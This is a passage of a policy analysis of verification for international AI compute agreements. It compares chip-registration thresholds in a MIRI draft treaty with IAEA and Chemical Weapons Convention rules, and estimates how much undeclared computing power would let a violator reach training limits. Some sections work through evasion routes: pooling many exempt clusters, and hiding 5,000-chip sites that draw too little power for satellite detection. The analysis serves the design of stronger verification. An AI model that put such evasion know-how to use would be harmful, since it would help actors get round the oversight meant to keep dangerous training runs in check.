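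Whether the forty-first card matters depends on the ambiguity in MIRI's wording. The RTX 5000 Ada uses ordinary graphics memory, which counts if the limit covers all "accelerator memory", but not if it covers only the high-bandwidth kind that MIRI's explanation and Rahman's paper specify. The two readings give very different results:

| Holding with exactly 1,280 GB | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | If all accelerator memory counts | If only high-bandwidth memory counts |
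|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | Covered from the 17th | Covered from the 17th |
| 40 RTX 5090s | 16.9 | Already covered by speed | Already covered by speed |
| 40 RTX 5000 Adas | 10.5 | Covered from the 41st | Covered from the 61st |
| 10 DGX Sparks | 1.3 | Covered from the 11th | Covered from the 127th |

The choice of reading makes no difference for the RTX 5090, because 38 of them already exceed the speed limit. It matters most for products with a lot of memory and little speed. On the broad reading, a university lab with eleven DGX Sparks, which together are barely faster than one H100, would have to register them and move them to a monitored site. In 2025 Apple sold a version of its Mac Studio desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics processor can use. If the technical body decided that these count as AI chips, three in one office would be enough to trigger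 the same requirements.

The drafters' other statements don't settle the question. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI* says inspectors could recognize current AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, which favors the narrow reading. But under *Article II*, AI chips may include hardware designed for something else that can be effectively repurposed. Rahman argues that the memory limit would burden few people, partly because render farms with ordinary graphics memory fall well below it. That is true of a studio like this one only on the narrow reading.

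The narrow reading is also easier to verify. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could compare their sales with the number of chips declared. But this reading relies on AI chips using high-bandwidth memory, and that is already changing. Qualcomm has announced a data-center accelerator, the AI200, with 768 gigabytes of the kind of memory used in phones. Two AI200s would have more memory than 16 H100s, but the narrow reading would not count them.

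A better rule would use both measures but apply them differently. The speed limit would cover every kind of chip, so no one could avoid it by filling a warehouse with gaming cards. The memory limit would cover all types of memory on products designed or marketed for data centers, and would ignore gaming cards, workstation cards and desktop machines. The export-control test would be good enough for the memory limit, because the speed limit would still cover any card its maker had labeled misleadingly. The drawback is that some groups of workstation cards with a lot of memory would go undeclared. A holder could leave up to 31 RTX PRO 6000s off the register, even though together they have more than twice the memory of 16 H100s.

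Under this rule the studio would have nothing to declare until it had 61 cards. At that size, someone would spend an hour or so filling in a form. Under the MIRI draft the studio would also have to send the cards to a monitored site, even though its artists need them at their desks.

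## How much uncounted computing power could an agreement tolerate?

The tolerable gap depends mostly on how large a training run the agreement is meant to prevent. If the limit is 10²⁷ operations, undeclared chips could reach it in a year only if they made up more than about 1 percent of the world's AI chips. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, three clusters just small enough to escape registration could together reach the limit in a year. Nuclear and chemical treaties also exempt small amounts from inspection, but some cap the total a country may hold under the exemption. Chip proposals don't appear to include such a cap.

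### What nuclear inspectors try to catch

The IAEA doesn't try to detect every missing gram of nuclear material. Its model for agreements with countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), sets the goal as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities". In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA acknowledges that it can't provide absolute assurance and aims for "credible" assurance instead.

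A significant quantity of nuclear material is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

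The IAEA's inspectors have to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity of nuclear material between visits, so cutting the figure for plutonium to 4 kilograms would require about twice as many inspections. Moore explains that any change to the figures is politically charged because the IAEA is chronically short of money. The agency still uses the figures it published in 1980.

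For each area they check, nuclear inspectors also have to report the "material unaccounted for", which is the difference between the records and a physical count, along with its margin of error. A chip verifier could similarly take the makers' shipments to a country, subtract exports, scrapped chips and declared chips, and publish what is left.

### Small amounts under a national ceiling

Under paragraph 37 of the model agreement, a country can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material from inspection. The country's exempt total may never exceed 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium's weight adjusted for its enrichment, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. One kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity, the IAEA's estimate of how much material a bomb could require, so a country's exempt plutonium and enriched uranium together would fall far short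 of a bomb by that standard. Ten tonnes of natural uranium is a full significant quantity, but it would need a lot of further processing before it could be used in a weapon.

A country has to request the exemption, so the IAEA knows what it has exempted. An exclusion threshold for chips would normally apply automatically, without a request.

The model agreement also has rules for small amounts that add up. Exempt material comes back under inspection if someone stores it with inspected material. A country must give notice of small shipments if those sent to the same destination within three months total more than one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives less weight to less enriched uranium. A chip agreement could treat one buyer's series of small purchases the same way.

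Laboratories and other small users may hold nuclear material that isn't exempt, but not enough of it to count as nuclear facilities. The threshold is one effective kilogram, which for uranium enriched to 4 percent is 625 kilograms. The country must still give the IAEA each user's name and address and describe what the material is for. Such a user is probably the closest nuclear equivalent of a university with a couple of AI servers. Under similar rules, the university would have much lighter obligations than a large data center, but inspectors would still know it existed.

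The IAEA learned from experience that even countries with almost no nuclear material should report what they have. In the 1970s it introduced the small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the inspection rules for countries with little or no nuclear material. The original version let these countries hold small amounts without reporting them. By 2005, when the protocol was in force with 76 countries, the IAEA's governing board had concluded that the protocol was a weakness in the inspection system.

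The board kept the protocol but revised its terms, which appear in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006). Countries now have to submit an initial report of all their nuclear material and accept inspections. A country that has a nuclear facility, or has decided to build one, can't use the protocol. Under the old terms, the IAEA largely had to take a country's word that it was still below the limit. A chip agreement that requires no information about exempt holdings would put its verifier in the same position.

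### Limits for a site and limits for a country

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both kinds of limit. For the most dangerous chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin, it sets a national ceiling of 1 tonne at any time, according to *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in Accordance with Article VI*, a copy of part of the treaty posted by the Federation of American Scientists.

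For less dangerous chemicals that also have industrial uses, a company must file a detailed declaration if one site handles more than a set amount in a year. The threshold is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) gives the example of a site where three plants produce 20, 25 and 15 kilograms of a chemical with a 100-kilogram threshold. The total is 60 kilograms, so the company doesn't have to file. Companies add up only what is on one site, so ten sites could produce 90 kilograms each, or 900 kilograms in total, and none would have to file.

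A second report covers this gap. To make countries' figures more consistent, the convention's members decided in 2002 that everyone who makes, uses or trades these chemicals must report basic quantities to their own government "regardless of the volumes involved". The government then sends a national total to the organization that enforces the convention. According to the UK government's *Aggregate national data electronic declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals* (2025), reporting these quantities doesn't by itself make a company subject to international inspection. The 60-kilogram site is therefore part of the national total, although inspectors may never visit it.

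For a third group of chemicals, the convention requires sites to declare production above 30 tonnes a year but lets inspectors visit only those that produce more than 200 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). A chip agreement could likewise ask small owners to file a declaration without sending inspectors to them or making them move their machines.

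### Leaving out what nobody can see

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, so testing moved underground. Countries have carried out about 1,500 underground nuclear tests, roughly three times as many as in the atmosphere.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a better model for chips. It limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but weapon designers couldn't predict the exact size of an explosion. The two governments therefore agreed not to count one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations, although either side could request consultations.

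A chip agreement could make a similar allowance for a university that turns out to have 20 H100s when the threshold is 16. Seismologists could estimate the size of an underground test from another country, but nobody can measure a small cluster from outside, so a verifier who finds one unintended breach may have missed many others. The allowance for chips should therefore be stricter, and apply only after the owner reports the mistake or explains it to inspectors.

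### Do chip proposals cap the exempt total?

Baker and colleagues want verifiers to confirm that there are no undeclared "large-scale" clusters that could be used for violations. Like the IAEA's significant quantity, this standard covers only amounts large enough to matter, not every chip, but it has no numerical threshold.

Koopmanschap and Barten use two different standards. They require verifiers to monitor all combinations of chips above an agreement's compute threshold, and they note that undetected chips could break the agreement if their combined computing power exceeded it. This would in effect cap total undetected computing power at the threshold. But they define success in finding hidden capacity as leaving no single facility above the threshold unknown. A country with a thousand small unmonitored clusters could meet that definition even if the clusters' combined computing power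 exceeded the threshold.

Their table of thresholds in existing proposals lists limits on training, on further training of finished models and on hardware speed, but none on a country's total exempt hardware. Scher and colleagues want the vast majority of AI chips to end up in monitored facilities, but their definition of a covered cluster applies to one cluster at a time, so a country could have any number of separate exempt clusters.

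### One percent of the world's chips

Suppose that countries' declarations together miss 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents (8-bit) that makers had sold by the end of 2025. The missing 200,000 would be enough for 12,500 clusters of 16. If they ran for a year at half their rated 8-bit speed, they would perform:

200,000 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 × 31.5 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ operations

Pooling so many separate clusters would waste most of this computing power. Epoch AI's extrapolation implies a roughly sixfold loss, which would leave about 10²⁷ useful operations, twice as many as the largest training run of 2025 used.

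*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both propose a training ban at 10²⁷ operations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would set the ban at 10²⁵. The missing chips could only just reach the higher limit, but they could perform a hundred times as many operations as the lower one allows and a thousand times as many as the MIRI draft allows.

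The calculation also works in reverse, to find how many exempt clusters would be enough to reach each limit. One cluster of 16 H100s performs about 5 × 10²³ operations a year. If each eightfold increase in participants raises the computation needed by another factor of 1.5, as in Epoch's extrapolation, then *N* clusters would perform this many useful operations in a year:

*N* × 5 × 10²³ ÷ 1.5^(log₈ *N*)

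| Training ban | Proposal | Exempt clusters that could reach it in a year | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 3 | 48 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 42 | About 670 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 10²⁷ | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | About 12,600 | About 200,000 | 1 in 100 |

The last row is the least certain, because nobody has tested pooling with thousands of participants. It may also overstate how much uncounted computing power an agreement could tolerate. If an agreement counts every operation performed, as the MIRI draft does, wasted operations count toward the limit. Two clusters would then reach 10²⁴ operations, and about 2,000 clusters, or 32,000 H100-equivalents, would reach 10²⁷.

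No current estimate of the world's chips is accurate enough to reveal a 1 percent gap. Epoch AI's mistake over Oracle's chips was about five times that size. Its *AI Chip Owners* also warns that errors for different owners may be correlated, because the figures all depend on the same estimate of total sales. A verifier would need the makers' shipping records to have any chance of noticing 200,000 missing chips.

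A percentage would also be a poor standard for individual countries. The United States has roughly 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million, so a 1 percent allowance would let the United States leave out 140,000 and China only 20,000. The IAEA avoids this problem by using the same significant quantity for every country, and an AI agreement could do the same.

The standard would also need a time limit, because an undeclared chip performs more operations every month, whereas 8 kilograms of missing plutonium stays 8 kilograms. The table uses a limit of one year. If verifiers could count on finding a secret network within three months, they could tolerate at least four times as many missing chips. If they needed ten years, a single exempt cluster would have time to complete five training runs of 10²⁴ operations.

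### What a national ceiling would look like

A national ceiling on uncounted computing power copied from the nuclear rule for plutonium would be an eighth of the amount that matters. For a training ban at 10²⁷ operations, that is about 25,000 H100-equivalents (8-bit), or about 1,560 clusters of the largest exempt size. For a ban at 10²⁵, it is 84 H100-equivalents, or five clusters. For the MIRI draft's ban, it is six H100s, fewer than one standard server holds.

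A ceiling therefore makes sense only with a high training limit. Even then, large countries might exceed it on the first day. If a tenth of the million untraced H100-equivalents are in groups of 16 or fewer, those groups hold about 100,000 worldwide. Gaming cards would have to be excluded, since they total perhaps 10 to 15 million H100-equivalents, hundreds of times the ceiling.

Checking a ceiling requires a rough estimate of how much computing power the exempt owners have. Governments could get one without inspecting every owner by using the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. Every owner of an AI server, however small, would report it to their own government, which would give the other parties only a total. Inspectors could test the total with a random survey of firms. Because a survey gives a range, they should compare the top of that range with the ceiling.

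The MIRI draft couldn't rely on this method, because its training limit is so low that almost any exempt total would exceed the ceiling. The draft has to depend more on its ban on joint training and on informants who report violations.

### Many owners or one government

The 12,500 clusters in the example would belong to universities, hospitals, startups and other unconnected owners, and nobody would be organizing them into a single training run. This is a good reason not to treat the whole remainder as one secret cluster, but it is less reassuring the lower the training limit is. A run of 10²⁷ operations in a year would need practically all the owners to take part. A run of 10²⁵ would need about one owner in 300, and a run of 10²⁴ would need only three owners.

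A private group would have to buy or rent the chips. At $30,000 each, the 48 H100s that could reach 10²⁴ operations in a year cost about $1.4 million, which many startups could afford. The 670 needed for 10²⁵ cost about $20 million. The 200,000 needed for 10²⁷ cost about $6 billion, so only a very large company could buy them, and its suppliers would know about the purchase.

If the group rented machines instead, any of the owners might report it. If each had a 1 percent chance of doing so during the year, the chance of at least one report would be 3 percent with three owners, 34 percent with 42, and nearly 100 percent with 12,500.

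Some violations need so few chips that no count could prevent them. Aarne and Petrie, who discuss chips with built-in security devices, think that tampering with even a few of these chips could let someone break rules on running or fine-tuning models. Tampering with just one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. The best defense against such copying is to secure the models themselves.

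A government has more options because it doesn't need the owners' consent. It can identify many of them from tax and customs records, order them to connect or hand over their machines, and forbid them to disclose this. Holdings that were honestly exempt when the agreement began could therefore later become part of a state project.

In nuclear analysis, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. The equivalent here is how long a government would need to pass a limit on computing operations. With 200,000 H100-equivalents and a sixfold loss in efficiency, it could pass 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours and 10²⁵ in three and a half days, but it would need nearly a year to reach 10²⁷. Connecting the machines and getting the software to work would probably take much longer than eight hours. If the limit were low, the verifier's main chance to notice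 would be during that preparation, and thousands of owners would know that the government had taken their servers.

A government could also leave larger clusters out of its declaration from the start. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide separate clusters of 5,000 each. Forty such clusters would hold the same 200,000 chips, but pooling them would waste only about half of their computation. They could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, three times as many as the same chips scattered among 12,500 owners. Each site would draw about 5 megawatts, less than the 10 megawatts at which satellite searches become reliable.

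The danger of an undeclared total therefore depends on who controls the chips as well as how many there are. A verifier should worry more about 20,000 missing chips that one ministry might control than about 100,000 spread among small firms. China's smuggled chips are a difficult case because they include both large shipments and small lots. If China left them all out of its declaration, Epoch AI's middle estimate implies a gap of 660,000 H100-equivalents (8-bit), more than three times the gap in the example.

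Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments should instead aim for a warning before a country gains any meaningful unauthorized advantage in AI development. This standard tolerates a fairly large amount of uncounted computing power while every country is still training larger models, because a secret run has to compete with the leading companies. It tolerates much less once the others have stopped, because a secret run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations would match or exceed the largest runs of late 2026, and nobody else would be permitted to catch up.

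### How the tolerance shrinks

If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train when the agreement begins would take about a third of that a year later. The number of exempt clusters needed to train it would fall even more, by almost a factor of four, because training across fewer clusters wastes less computation.

| Years after the agreement begins | Operations for the same ability | Exempt clusters that could do it in a year | H100-equivalents (8-bit) |
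|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 12,600 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3,200 | 52,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 820 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 210 | 3,400 |

A gap of 200,000 H100-equivalents that was just tolerable on the first day would be about 60 times too large after three years, even if nobody acquired another chip. Chip failures would help very little. If a tenth of the missing chips failed each year, 146,000 would still be working at the end of the third year.

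If new chips also escaped the count, a secret project could gain computing power without using more electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, a 5-megawatt building that can hold 5,000 H100s today could hold new chips equivalent to about 20,000 H100s in three years. This is a good reason to track new chips from the factory, which would limit any secret project to aging hardware.

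Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement would have to lower its threshold over time to keep covering the same dangers. The IAEA's experience suggests that the parties should settle the timetable at the start. Each reduction would mean more inspections and higher costs, and these two obstacles have made the IAEA's own figures hard to change for more than forty years.

A ban on research into better algorithms could slow the rate at which the tolerable gap shrinks. If it cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the tolerable gap after three years would be about 76,000 H100-equivalents instead of 3,400.
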